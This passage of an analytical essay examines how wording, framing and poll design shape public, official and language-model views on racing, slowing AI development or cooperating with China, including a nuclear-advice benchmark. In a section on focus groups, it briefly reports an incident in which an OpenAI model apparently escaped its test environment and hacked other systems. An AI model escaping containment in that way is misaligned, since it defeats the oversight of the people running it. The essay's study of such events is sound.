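With the 10% median from the loss-of-control question, restraint could hold only if disaster were more than nine times as bad as winning is good. With the 5% median from the general question, disaster would have to be more than 19 times as bad. With odds of 1 in 15 million, it would have to be about 15 million times as bad, and almost nobody would bother to negotiate. An official who thinks disaster would be 12 times as bad as winning is good would conclude from the 10% median that restraint could hold and from the 5% median that it could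 not, although the same population of researchers supplied both in the same month.

If AI could do every task in 17 years, an agreement would have to come soon to be of any use, whereas 34 years would leave time to wait for better inspection methods. Someone who read only that all occupations would have an even chance of automation by 2116 might leave the matter to later generations. But Abraham and colleagues' model implies that an agreement enforced by later punishment is harder to sustain when AGI is close, so wording that yields an earlier date can make such an agreement seem both more urgent and less likely to last.

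Readers rarely see more than one of the wordings. In January 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* observed that the headlines about the AI Impacts survey were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. They could have reported that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from very capable AI were more likely than bad ones, or that 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The groups overlapped, since nearly half of the optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

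The gap between the forecasts also depends on which probability is reported. In 2023, the forecasts for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart at a 50% chance but only ten years apart at a 10% chance, with dates of 2027 and 2037. A government that plans around the 50% date could consider an agreement urgent or needless, depending on which forecast it read. For a government that would act on a 10% chance, both dates fell within 14 years of the survey.

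## Experiments and polls on racing, slowing down and cooperating

Governments also have to consider what voters will accept. Both sides of the debate over how fast to develop AI cite polls to show that voters agree with them, and some of these polls seem to contradict one another. Experiments are the better place to start, because they can show whether describing the issue differently changes people's answers.

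### Messages about competition with China

In a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) tested short positive and negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered stated support for regulating AI, and the negative messages raised it. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. But these were emphasis frames that gave people different information, and they were not about racing or cooperation.

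For messages about racing, the most direct test is older. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, having published their analysis plan in advance. All the respondents read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the US and China spending billions of dollars on systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three messages:

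- The nationalist message reported that some military and industry leaders wanted the US to invest much more to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk's prediction that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
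- The common-humanity message gave the same warning, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking on both the dangers of AI and the good it could do for the world.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI so that it "doesn't fall behind China's" capabilities, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The results below come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, and the correlations from its *Appendix C*.

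| Message | Agree with military investment | Disagree | Agree with cooperation | Disagree | Correlation between the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% | −0.06 |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% | −0.03 |
| War risk | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% | −0.12 |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% | −0.01 |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect, and only on views on military investment. Agreement fell by about three percentage points, and disagreement rose by six. Zhang and Dafoe report that the message reduced agreement by 27%, but that figure is not in percentage points.

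The 27% seems to be the relative fall in an average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from +2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement, and gave people who answered "don't know" the overall average. The published tables imply an average of about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 after the war-risk message, which is 27% lower. But that percentage depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5%. The effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, a measure that doesn't depend on the numbering. Zhang and Dafoe write in their summary that the message "slightly decreases" support, which is a much better description.

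The effect could also be partly luck. Zhang and Dafoe compared three messages with the control group on two statements, for six comparisons in total. By a rough calculation from their tables, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1.5% of the time in a single comparison, but about 9% of the time in at least one of six.

The common-humanity message is another reason for doubt. Its opening paragraph was identical to the war-risk message's, but support for military investment was almost the same among people who read it as in the control group. Musk's claim that competition itself causes war may have changed people's minds, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled out the warning, but this experiment can't show which explanation is right.

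The experiment also doesn't show the effect of calling the situation an arms race, because every group had already read that it was one. The nationalist message may have had no clear effect because it added little to what people had just read. To test the race frame, a researcher would need a group that read about the same spending by the same two countries, with the words "arms race" left out of both the introduction and the statements.

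The correlation between the two ratings was only −0.05 across all the groups, which is perhaps more informative than the messages. It would have been strongly negative if people had seen military investment and cooperation as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that many people don't think the two policies exclude each other. That position is coherent, and the US held it during the Cold War, when it built nuclear weapons while negotiating limits on them.

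Another possible explanation for the correlation is acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with almost any survey statement. These people would agree with both statements here, which would raise the correlation and could hide a real conflict in other people's views. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) guarded against this by having participants rate both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and a version with "oppose" in place of "support". The researchers reversed the second score before averaging the two, so someone who agreed with both ended up near the middle.

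### Pilots and campaign messages

Three small pilot experiments tried something more dramatic than a news article. In one, 42 members of an online community interested in AI estimated the chance that the US and China would cooperate in various ways over the next 100 years. Before answering, about half of them had to imagine being the US president. China was about to hand control of its military to an AI that was rapidly improving itself, and their advisers wanted an immediate attack. Would they authorize it? The people who had faced this decision gave higher estimates for all four kinds of cooperation:

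| Event in the next 100 years | Without the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved to a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

The combined result was just statistically significant (p = 0.040). But in a later pilot with 40 people in the US, considering a similar crisis had no significant effect on support for cooperation. In a pilot with 39 people, asking participants whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI also had no significant effect.

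An experiment with about 20 people in each group will miss an effect of 0.6 standard deviations more than half the time, and an effect that size would be four times as large as the war-risk effect in 2018. The two failures are therefore weak evidence. So is the success, which also concerned what people expected to happen rather than what they wanted.

Scores in the later pilots also had little room to rise, since the average for "No single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI" was above 6 out of 7 in both. One reader of the results pointed out that people would probably say the same about sole control over anything. In the crisis pilot, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized the attack, though the two groups had similar attitudes to cooperation. Here too, support for cooperating with China did not rule out support for using force against it.

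Campaigners have run larger tests of which dangers people respond to. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. If campaigners for a slowdown act on this result, they will talk about employment and children even when their main worry is extinction. This might win them more support, but a voter who wants protection from job losses does not necessarily support an agreement with China about superintelligence.

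Real events may make catastrophic risks from AI easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first round, warnings about catastrophe from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious concludes that the example made catastrophic risk plausible to them.

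That may well be right, but Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect. If the example did change people's minds, it gave them new evidence, so their reaction may not have been a bias.

Some of the conservative men feared that nothing would make China restrain itself if the US regulated its own companies. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. The stag hunt would predict this position, since a player who refuses to show restraint alone may be happy to do so if others do too. A poll limited to American regulation could record these men as opponents of restraint.

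### What different poll questions measure

Polls on the pace of AI mostly ask people to judge the present speed, rate how important a goal is, choose one of two goals or, less often, compare whole policies.

The AP-NORC question, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, is of the first kind. Respondents didn't have to say what they would give up for a slower pace. The Los Angeles Times reported that in the same poll, about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. People who rate goals one at a time can call all of them very important, so the ratings don't show what they would do if those goals conflicted.

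Ratings also depend on the scale and on which answers a writer groups together. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Of these, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the US to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too or not at all important. A writer could report a 43% minority or, by including "somewhat important", a 77% majority.

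*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 adults a similar question, using a numerical scale. In that survey, 72% rated the importance of US leadership at 6 out of 10 or higher, and 37% gave it a 10. A 6 out of 10 may mean much the same as "somewhat important", in which case the two surveys hardly differ, and the gap between this 72% and Pew's 43% does not show that Americans had lost interest in winning.

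RAND, the think tank where Sargent and colleagues work, has drawn two rather different conclusions from this research. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly fits the White House's description of a race for dominance. Sargent and colleagues instead stress the answers to another question, about whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. More than half of those who chose one of the organizational options picked a multinational or public-private partnership.

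Both messages have support in the data, but the evidence for international control is weaker than it looks. The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, but people could also have chosen it because they distrusted everyone on the list. A public-private partnership also doesn't have to involve another country. People who cared more about US leadership were more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above", but they were also more likely to choose every other option over it. This may only mean that they had firmer opinions.

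In a December 2025 Fox News poll, conducted by a Democratic and a Republican polling firm, 1,001 registered voters had to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 preferred careful development, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement.

In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, the polling firm Change Research paired the option of stricter AI rules with a warning that the US might lose its lead to China. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still chose the rules. A majority had also preferred stricter rules in a March 2025 survey, where the stated downside was that American companies would be less competitive. Most voters in that earlier survey also wanted to preserve America's lead and slow China's progress. Swartz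 concludes that voters want both safety and a lead over China, and choose safety when they must choose between them.

This is the strongest polling evidence that talk of China doesn't determine most voters' views on regulation, since the question mentions the drawback that opponents of regulation emphasize. It doesn't show how much of a lead voters would give up, because falling behind could mean losing a lead of one month or of five years. Stricter rules also don't necessarily mean a slowdown, since a company might meet them without losing any time.

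### The same ban at 63% and 21%

Public support for a policy also depends on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. One of the policies was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Not sure |
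|---|---|---|---|
| Required standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Required standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters would choose a ban or that only 21% would. Voters with consistent preferences can produce both figures, because someone who likes required standards best, a ban second best and no regulation least would choose a ban over no regulation but not over required standards. The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern with local data centres. In that case the ban was worded identically both times, and its support fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from a data centre with no AI rules to one with guardrails.

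The respondents had different options, so these large changes aren't framing effects. They matter just as much as framing effects to anyone reading a poll, though. If a question offers only a race or a ban, many people who would have preferred something milder will choose the ban.

The AI Policy Institute also claims that support for oversight persists when the wording changes, because support ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. But the questions were about different policies, including national-security testing, drug-style approval and government-led standards, so the range reflects real differences between the proposals as well as the effect of wording. A proper test would describe the same proposal in eight ways.

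Of 15 measures that the AI Policy Institute compared by party, international coordination with allies on standards had the least support among both Democrats (55%) and Republicans (49%). This result is even weaker evidence about support for an agreement with China, because the measure involved allies.

### Choosing between whole packages

Real policies combine a goal, an authority and a cost. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested preferences for such combinations in a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a proposal at once. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at innovation or safety, relied on government or companies, and operated at a national or international level. Respondents first read a balanced account of the benefits and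 risks.

The main measure is how often people choose a proposal with a given feature, averaged over everything else in the pair. Safety proposals won 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. This understates the preference, because some pairs contained two safety proposals or two innovation proposals, and those pairs always split evenly between winner and loser. If Lundgren and Tallberg drew the features independently, half of the pairs were like this. Writing q for the share of wins for safety when the two proposals had different goals,

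0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × q = 56%

so q is 62%. That is a clear majority, but well short of the 8 in 10 who chose careful development in the Fox News poll.

The two results are not directly comparable, because the 62% covers seven countries and US respondents had one of the stronger preferences for safety. Still, this design would be expected to produce a smaller majority. Respondents also had to consider who would regulate AI and at what level, so they could reject a proposal they liked in one respect because they disliked it in another. "Innovation" is also a more attractive goal than moving fast to beat a rival.

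Across all the countries, people preferred international regulation to national regulation by a few points, and by more when the subject was war. US respondents had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. So the publics of the two countries whose agreement matters most were the least keen on international regulation. The US average could reflect indifference, or an even split between people who strongly favour international rules and people who strongly oppose them.

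It also doesn't contradict the 2018 finding that roughly 50% of Americans agreed the US should work hard to cooperate with China. People can support cooperation when a pollster asks about it alone and still not prefer it to national regulation. A government seeking approval for a treaty might care more about whether people support cooperation, while one deciding whether to seek a treaty at all might care more about whether they prefer it to regulation.

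### Taking a poll question apart

In a June 2024 poll quoted by TIME, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans to choose between two approaches to AI. One was "taking a careful controlled approach" by preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the US. The other was "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" in order "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans preferred the careful approach.

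The wording of the careful option favors it, because few people want a careless or uncontrolled approach to anything. The option also assumes that the controls would work, although a terrorist might get a similar tool from another country. It mentions no drawbacks, such as a delay to useful products or a smaller lead over China.

The fast option is extreme, since "as fast as possible" leaves no room for even a quick safety test. Its only stated benefit is being first, and it doesn't mention new medicines, economic growth or what the US would do with its advantage. The race frame may put off people who dislike the idea of a race, though it might seem to favour speed. "Extremely powerful AI" also sounds more like a threat than a benefit.

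The options are compatible. A company could develop AI at full speed and refuse to release its dangerous tools. A respondent who wanted both would have to choose one, and readers of the results couldn't tell whether the choice reflected a view about release or about the speed of development.

The question is biased towards restraint, as one might expect from an institute that TIME describes as advocating a more cautious path. An advocate of speed could easily bias it the other way by asking, "Should America keep its lead in AI, or tie its companies up in red tape while China catches up?" That wording would probably produce a very different majority.

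A more even question would be about one decision, with one reason on each side and a stated assumption about China:

> Should the US government require American companies to develop their most advanced AI more slowly over the next year than they now plan to, or should it let them keep to their plans?
>
> Some people think a slower pace could give researchers time to fix dangerous faults. Others think it could delay useful discoveries, such as new medical treatments.
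>
> *Version A:* Assume China would continue at its present speed.
>
> *Version B:* Assume China would slow down by the same amount, and that each country could check on the other.
>
> Answers: require a slower pace; let companies keep to their plans; no opinion.

A pollster would give each version to a random half of the sample and vary the order of the reasons and answers. The difference between A and B would show how much support for a slowdown depends on China's participation, but it wouldn't be a framing effect.

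To test for a framing effect, the pollster could split the Version A group again, starting the question with "In the race between the US and China" for half of them and "In the development of AI by the US and China" for the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, the pollster would need nearly 1,600 people for each wording. For a difference of ten points, they would need about 400. Most of the polls above had between 1,000 and 3,500 respondents in total, so they could test two wordings at most.

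This question isn't perfectly neutral. It treats the companies' plans as the default, and "dangerous faults" may make a stronger impression than "useful discoveries". The word "require" might put off people who want a slower pace but dislike government orders. Researchers can at least guess the direction of each bias and test for it.

### Why the polls give different answers

If one poll finds that 65% of Americans want to slow down AI development and another finds 35%, the wording could explain the gap, but so could the choice of respondents or the date. Many people may also have no settled opinion.

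The polls sampled different groups. AP-NORC and Pew surveyed adults, Fox News surveyed registered voters, mostly by phone, and the AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters from opt-in online panels. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, so a sample with too many of either would give a misleading total. Results can differ much more when the sample comes from another country. In the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, 80% of the students surveyed agreed that AI would do more good than harm.

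Opinion can also change between polls. In December 2025, Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Polls from before and after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 might differ because people had learned something new, even if most of Engagious' participants hadn't heard of the incident.

Many opinions on AI competition seem to be weakly held. In the Pew survey, 33% were not sure whether the US or China was more advanced in AI, 36% thought China was, and 12% thought the US was. Asking whether the US should "stay ahead" therefore presupposes a lead that only about one in eight Americans believes exists. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them, and 30% were neutral. The neutral respondents would have had to pick a side in a poll without a neutral option.

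Polls can disagree widely even if only a minority of people have weak opinions. If 35% of the public firmly wants to slow down, 35% firmly does not, and the other 30% go along with whichever option sounds better, then support for a slowdown could be 65% with one wording and 35% with another, without anyone with a firm opinion changing their answer. Both the wording and the weakness of some people's opinions would be part of the explanation.

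Researchers can still measure the effects of wording, date and sample separately. They can isolate wording with a split-sample test, and date by asking a similar sample exactly the same question later. To compare different kinds of sample, they need to ask the same question at the same time. Rethink Priorities' (2023) poll of 2,444 Americans in April 2023 shows how easily these effects get mixed up. It aimed to repeat and extend a recent YouGov poll, including questions about a pause in AI research, but as a conceptual replication with a new sample. If the results had differed, it would have been hard to tell whether the wording, date or sample was responsible.

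To find out how firm the opinions are, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question twice, a few weeks apart. If 30% have no settled view and choose at random between two answers, about 15% of the sample will change their answer the second time, though the overall percentages may hardly move. Researchers could then test the "race" and "development" wordings on both the people who changed their answers and those who didn't. If the wording affected only the people who changed their answers, politicians who rely on it would be winning support they could easily lose. If it affected the others just as much, weakly held opinions would not explain its effect.

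## Studies of policymakers and of the AI models that may advise them

Experiments on politicians give little support to the idea that wording sways officials' views on AI less than the average voter's, even though officials form opinions about policy for a living.

### Politicians and the public

In 2018 Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues published a set of decision experiments on sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, with ordinary citizens for comparison. One task was a version of the disease problem, and the politicians' willingness to gamble depended strongly on whether the problem described the outcomes as gains or losses. On some other tasks, the politicians were more likely than the citizens to stick with a policy presented as the status quo, and to persist with a course of action because they had already invested in it.

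If politicians behave this way over AI, a government that has spent years subsidizing data centres to win a race may be slow to change course, even after it stops believing in the race. The same habits would help protect an agreement once it was in force.

In a 2022 meta-analysis, Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental effects, each pair from the same experiment run on political elites and on the public. The two groups mostly responded in similar ways, and Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between them. Where elites and the public held different opinions on foreign policy, he attributed much of the difference to the kind of people who become elites, not to their expertise.

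Sheffer and colleagues think politicians are worse than citizens in some respects, while Kertzer thinks the differences are usually small. Both could be right, since politicians could differ greatly from citizens on a few tasks even if the average difference across many kinds of experiment is small. Neither result suggests that political experience protects people from framing.

Officials also rarely decide alone. In 2022, Kertzer and three co-authors ran three large experiments to test whether people in small groups correct each other's biases. The groups were as prone as individuals to take risks to avoid losses and to think less of a proposal because a rival had made it. Putting one member in charge made no significant difference. Real cabinets have staff, intelligence reports and weeks to argue, which these groups did not, but the results suggest that discussion alone does not remove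 these biases.

### Emails to state legislators

In a field experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff arranged for more than 7,000 US state legislators to receive emails about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others gave expert information, and the emails also differed in how they framed the issue. The researchers measured engagement with the emails, such as clicking on a link. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, even though AI is a technical subject.

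Clicks on an email are weak evidence of how legislators will vote. An aide may have clicked, or a legislator who dislikes the proposal may have wanted to find out what the other side is planning. If an email about falling behind China drew more clicks than one about safety, it would show that the topic of China catches legislators' attention, but not that they want to race. They will also have heard from party leaders, lobbyists and constituents by the time they vote.

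Researchers could follow the same legislators to see which bills they later sponsor or support. But one email probably has a tiny effect on a vote, and the country has only about 7,400 state legislators, so even an experiment on all of them could easily miss the effect.

### What local officials believed

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

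| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expect it to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The questions were identical in both years, so a change of wording can't explain these shifts. The party balance of the samples can't explain them either, since the second sample had slightly more Republicans, who were less keen on regulation. The most obvious cause is that officials had learned something about AI in the meantime, although Hatz and colleagues accept that other events could have contributed.

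The survey shows what officials believed, but not how easily different wording would have changed their answers about regulation. It also included no choice between racing, slowing down and reaching an agreement with China. The officials' opinions may have been easy to change, since just over half said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% said they did.

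Hatz and colleagues ran one small experiment. Before asking officials about AI's effect until 2100, they had a random group read that some children born in their community today might still be alive in that year. This emphasis frame draws attention to the distant future. Officials who read it were 0.12 points more optimistic on a five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.127).

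That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, by a rough calculation from the published figures, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to twice as large. So the experiment rules out a large effect, but not one as small as the war-risk message's effect on the public in 2018.

### People who play officials

Researchers can't yet observe governments negotiating over superintelligence, but they can study people role-playing it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually split into four teams, two representing the US and Chinese governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and research projects, which they could keep secret, and a facilitator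 then decided what happened.

The same patterns recurred across the games. When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in their own work. Teams sided with others from their own country, and the losing side sometimes used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Teams often tried to negotiate near the end, but under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that suited both governments, and some broke the agreements they did reach. The games that ended well almost always involved coordination.

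These games show that intelligent people can talk themselves into a dangerous race even when they know the risks. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included someone working in AI development or governance, or training to do so. But the sessions are weak evidence about what real governments would do.

The mix of players is one problem. The groups that booked sessions included university courses, student societies, think tanks and AI companies, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues list no category for governments. Players came mostly from the US and Europe and were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Teams representing China tended to take safety seriously, which shows how the players saw China but is little evidence about China itself.

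The people who reported the results also designed the game and ran the sessions, and their rulings helped decide how each story ended. They acknowledge this, and had a colleague who was not a facilitator lead them through their recollections. Written records existed for only 17 of the 43 games. They report that pausing before the most advanced AI often led to better outcomes, but this may be partly because the facilitators believed it would.

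The game's main limitation for studying framing is that every group got much the same frame. The designers built the game to resemble a race, with victory conditions for each team and rules under which companies pull ahead unless governments act early. Players who race under those rules may be responding to the incentives, the description, or both. To separate these effects, the designers could copy the experiments on the Community Game and the Wall Street Game by keeping the rules fixed and giving half the groups a briefing that describes a shared project instead of a contest.

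### Nuclear advice from language models

Officials and their staff can now also consult large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which are starting to be used in defence and national-security work. If an aide uses a model to draft a briefing, for example, the framing of the aide's question could carry over into the briefing and reach readers who never saw the question.

In the most relevant test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models scenarios written by international relations specialists and told the models to act as advisers. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis and the model had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

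Each crisis appeared in three versions. The first had no added sentences. The second added a warning that the state's survival was at stake and a line such as "Some decision makers are advocating for using a strategic nuclear strike." The third added the same kind of warning but mentioned a smaller, tactical strike. The table shows how often each model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in the first two versions.

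| Model | No added sentences | Survival warning and strategic strike | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.75% | 24.01% | +8.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.82% | 17.01% | +4.19 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.85% | 24.95% | +4.09 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.40% | 16.59% | +2.19 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.90% | 9.59% | +1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.56% | 10.65% | +1.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13.24% | 13.20% | −0.04 |
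| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.27% | 9.79% | −0.48 |

Only the first three changes were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The added sentences raised DeepSeek's rate by about half, or roughly one answer in 12. Nearly all of these answers were threats, since every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Claude's change was not significant. Its confidence interval runs from almost zero to 2.3 points, so Claude may have shifted slightly, but a shift as large as DeepSeek's is very unlikely. The version with a tactical strike had a significant effect only on DeepSeek, whose rate rose by 5.4 points.

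It is doubtful that this is a framing effect in the strict sense. The added sentences don't change the events or options, but they report that analysts see a threat to the state's survival and that some decision makers want a nuclear strike. An adviser could reasonably treat both as new information. So a change in a model's answer isn't necessarily evidence of bias, and a model that gives the same answer may be ignoring a relevant warning. Jensen and colleagues also always added the sentences in pairs, so their results don't show which one mattered.

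Other changes had larger effects than the added sentences. Averaged over all the models, the rate of nuclear recommendations was 31.1% when the state seeking advice was North Korea and 9.6% when it was the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real circumstances.

Changes in a model's answer are harder to excuse when the question is simply asked again. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. In 24% of the crisis questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42%. With thousands of answers for each version, this instability averages out and the shift in the table is still clear, but an official who asks once gets only one of those answers.

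### The questions closest to AI coordination

In another 25 scenarios, the models advised a state on whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement, which is much closer to the choice over AI. Claude advised against cooperation 54% of the time, although it was among the least forceful models in a crisis. GLM advised against it 72% of the time and Gemini 69%, while ERNIE recommended cooperation in 59% of its answers. A model that seems cautious about using weapons may therefore still advise against cooperating with a treaty.

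The benchmark can't show how framing affects that advice. Every arms control question included a sentence giving the opinion of local officials, so there was no version without that sentence for comparison.

The order of the two options mattered for some models. Llama picked whichever option came second 65% of the time. Because the order was random, this implies that it recommended cooperation about 31 percentage points more often when cooperation came second than when it came first. The same calculation gives a gap of about 24 points for GPT, nine for Claude and almost none for Gemini. Jensen and colleagues do not consider the order a major concern, which is reasonable for their averages because random ordering cancels out the effect. But a ministry that asks a model a question only once does not get this averaging, and the order changed Llama's recommendations far more than the survival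 warning changed any model's advice in a crisis.

The options were also too narrow. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Polls that offer only a race or a ban have a similar problem. If an aide asks a model whether the US should sign an AI agreement, yes or no, the answer may leave out a recommendation to sign if inspectors can verify that China complies.

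The benchmark has no human answers, so it can't show whether these models are steadier than officials. Its results apply only to the model versions tested, on nuclear policy questions in English. No one has tested whether these models' advice on an AI slowdown would change if the slowdown were described as a lost lead rather than a common effort.

### When the facts stay the same

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried harder to hold the facts fixed. They collected dilemmas about ethics, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicting personal obligations, each with two possible decisions. They then rewrote the dilemmas by stressing different values, presenting consequences as immediate or distant, or describing an option more vividly. On average, the models reversed 28.6% of their decisions when the description changed.

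Models also change their answers when someone rewords a question without trying to frame it, so that figure should be compared with the effect of ordinary rewording, which Hwang and colleagues also measured. The table shows their results averaged over three small models whose weights anyone can download.

| Type of framing | Decisions reversed by framing | Decisions reversed by ordinary rewording |
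|---|---|---|
| Stressing different values | 41% | 20% |
| Immediate or distant consequences | 30% | 20% |
| More vivid description | 13% | 15% |

Ordinary rewording accounted for much of the instability, and vivid language had no more effect than ordinary rewording. Stressing different values had the clearest effect, producing instability at about twice the rate of rewording.

Even this comparison probably overstates how much framing would matter in everyday use. Hwang and colleagues first recorded which decision a model preferred, then wrote the framing to favour the other one. Ordinary rewording didn't favour either decision. The results are therefore closer to the effect a determined advocate could achieve than to the effect of an official's careless wording.

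Some of the value frames also arguably change the facts they are supposed to keep fixed. In one example, a post containing a harmful ideology becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". Many readers would think these describe different posts. Another language model checked that the rewritten scenarios preserved the facts, and its ratings agreed fairly well with human ones. However, this check depends on judging whether two descriptions are equivalent, which is what people tend to dispute in arguments about framing.

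A test with correct answers avoids part of this difficulty, because a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about legal, medical, financial and robotics cases in many ways. For example, they might ask whether a case raises a certain legal issue, or state that it does not and ask the model to agree. Models could score well on average and still almost never answer every version of a case correctly.

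The second standard is very demanding. Each case with yes-or-no questions had at least 54 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases, even if framing had no effect on it. A near-zero score is therefore a good reason not to rely on one phrasing, but weak evidence that the model is following the questioner's assumptions. It would be more informative to compare the model's error rate when the question leans towards the right answer with its error rate when the question leans towards a wrong one.

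### From a test answer to real advice

These results all come from tests, and researchers have not yet measured their effect on real policy advice. Jensen and colleagues leave for future work whether the models' tendencies change decisions in more realistic settings. An analyst may notice a slanted answer, ask a follow-up question or discard the draft, but may also accept the answer because it agrees with an assumption the analyst put into the question.

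To test whether the framing in a model's instructions affects policy advice, researchers could give government analysts the same facts about a proposed AI agreement and ask each to write a recommendation with a model's help. The model's standing instructions would mention the race with China for a randomly chosen half of the analysts, and the development of AI in both countries for the rest. Comparing the finished recommendations would show how much the framing still affected the advice after the analysts had applied their own judgment. Adding a third group that worked without a model would show whether the model had made the advice better or worse.

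## The language of race and restraint in politics, and its link to policy

Lobbyists, journalists and presidents described AI as a contest with China years before officials could consult chatbots about it. Researchers can count how often people use such language, but it is much harder to tell whether it changed what governments did.

### Counting frames

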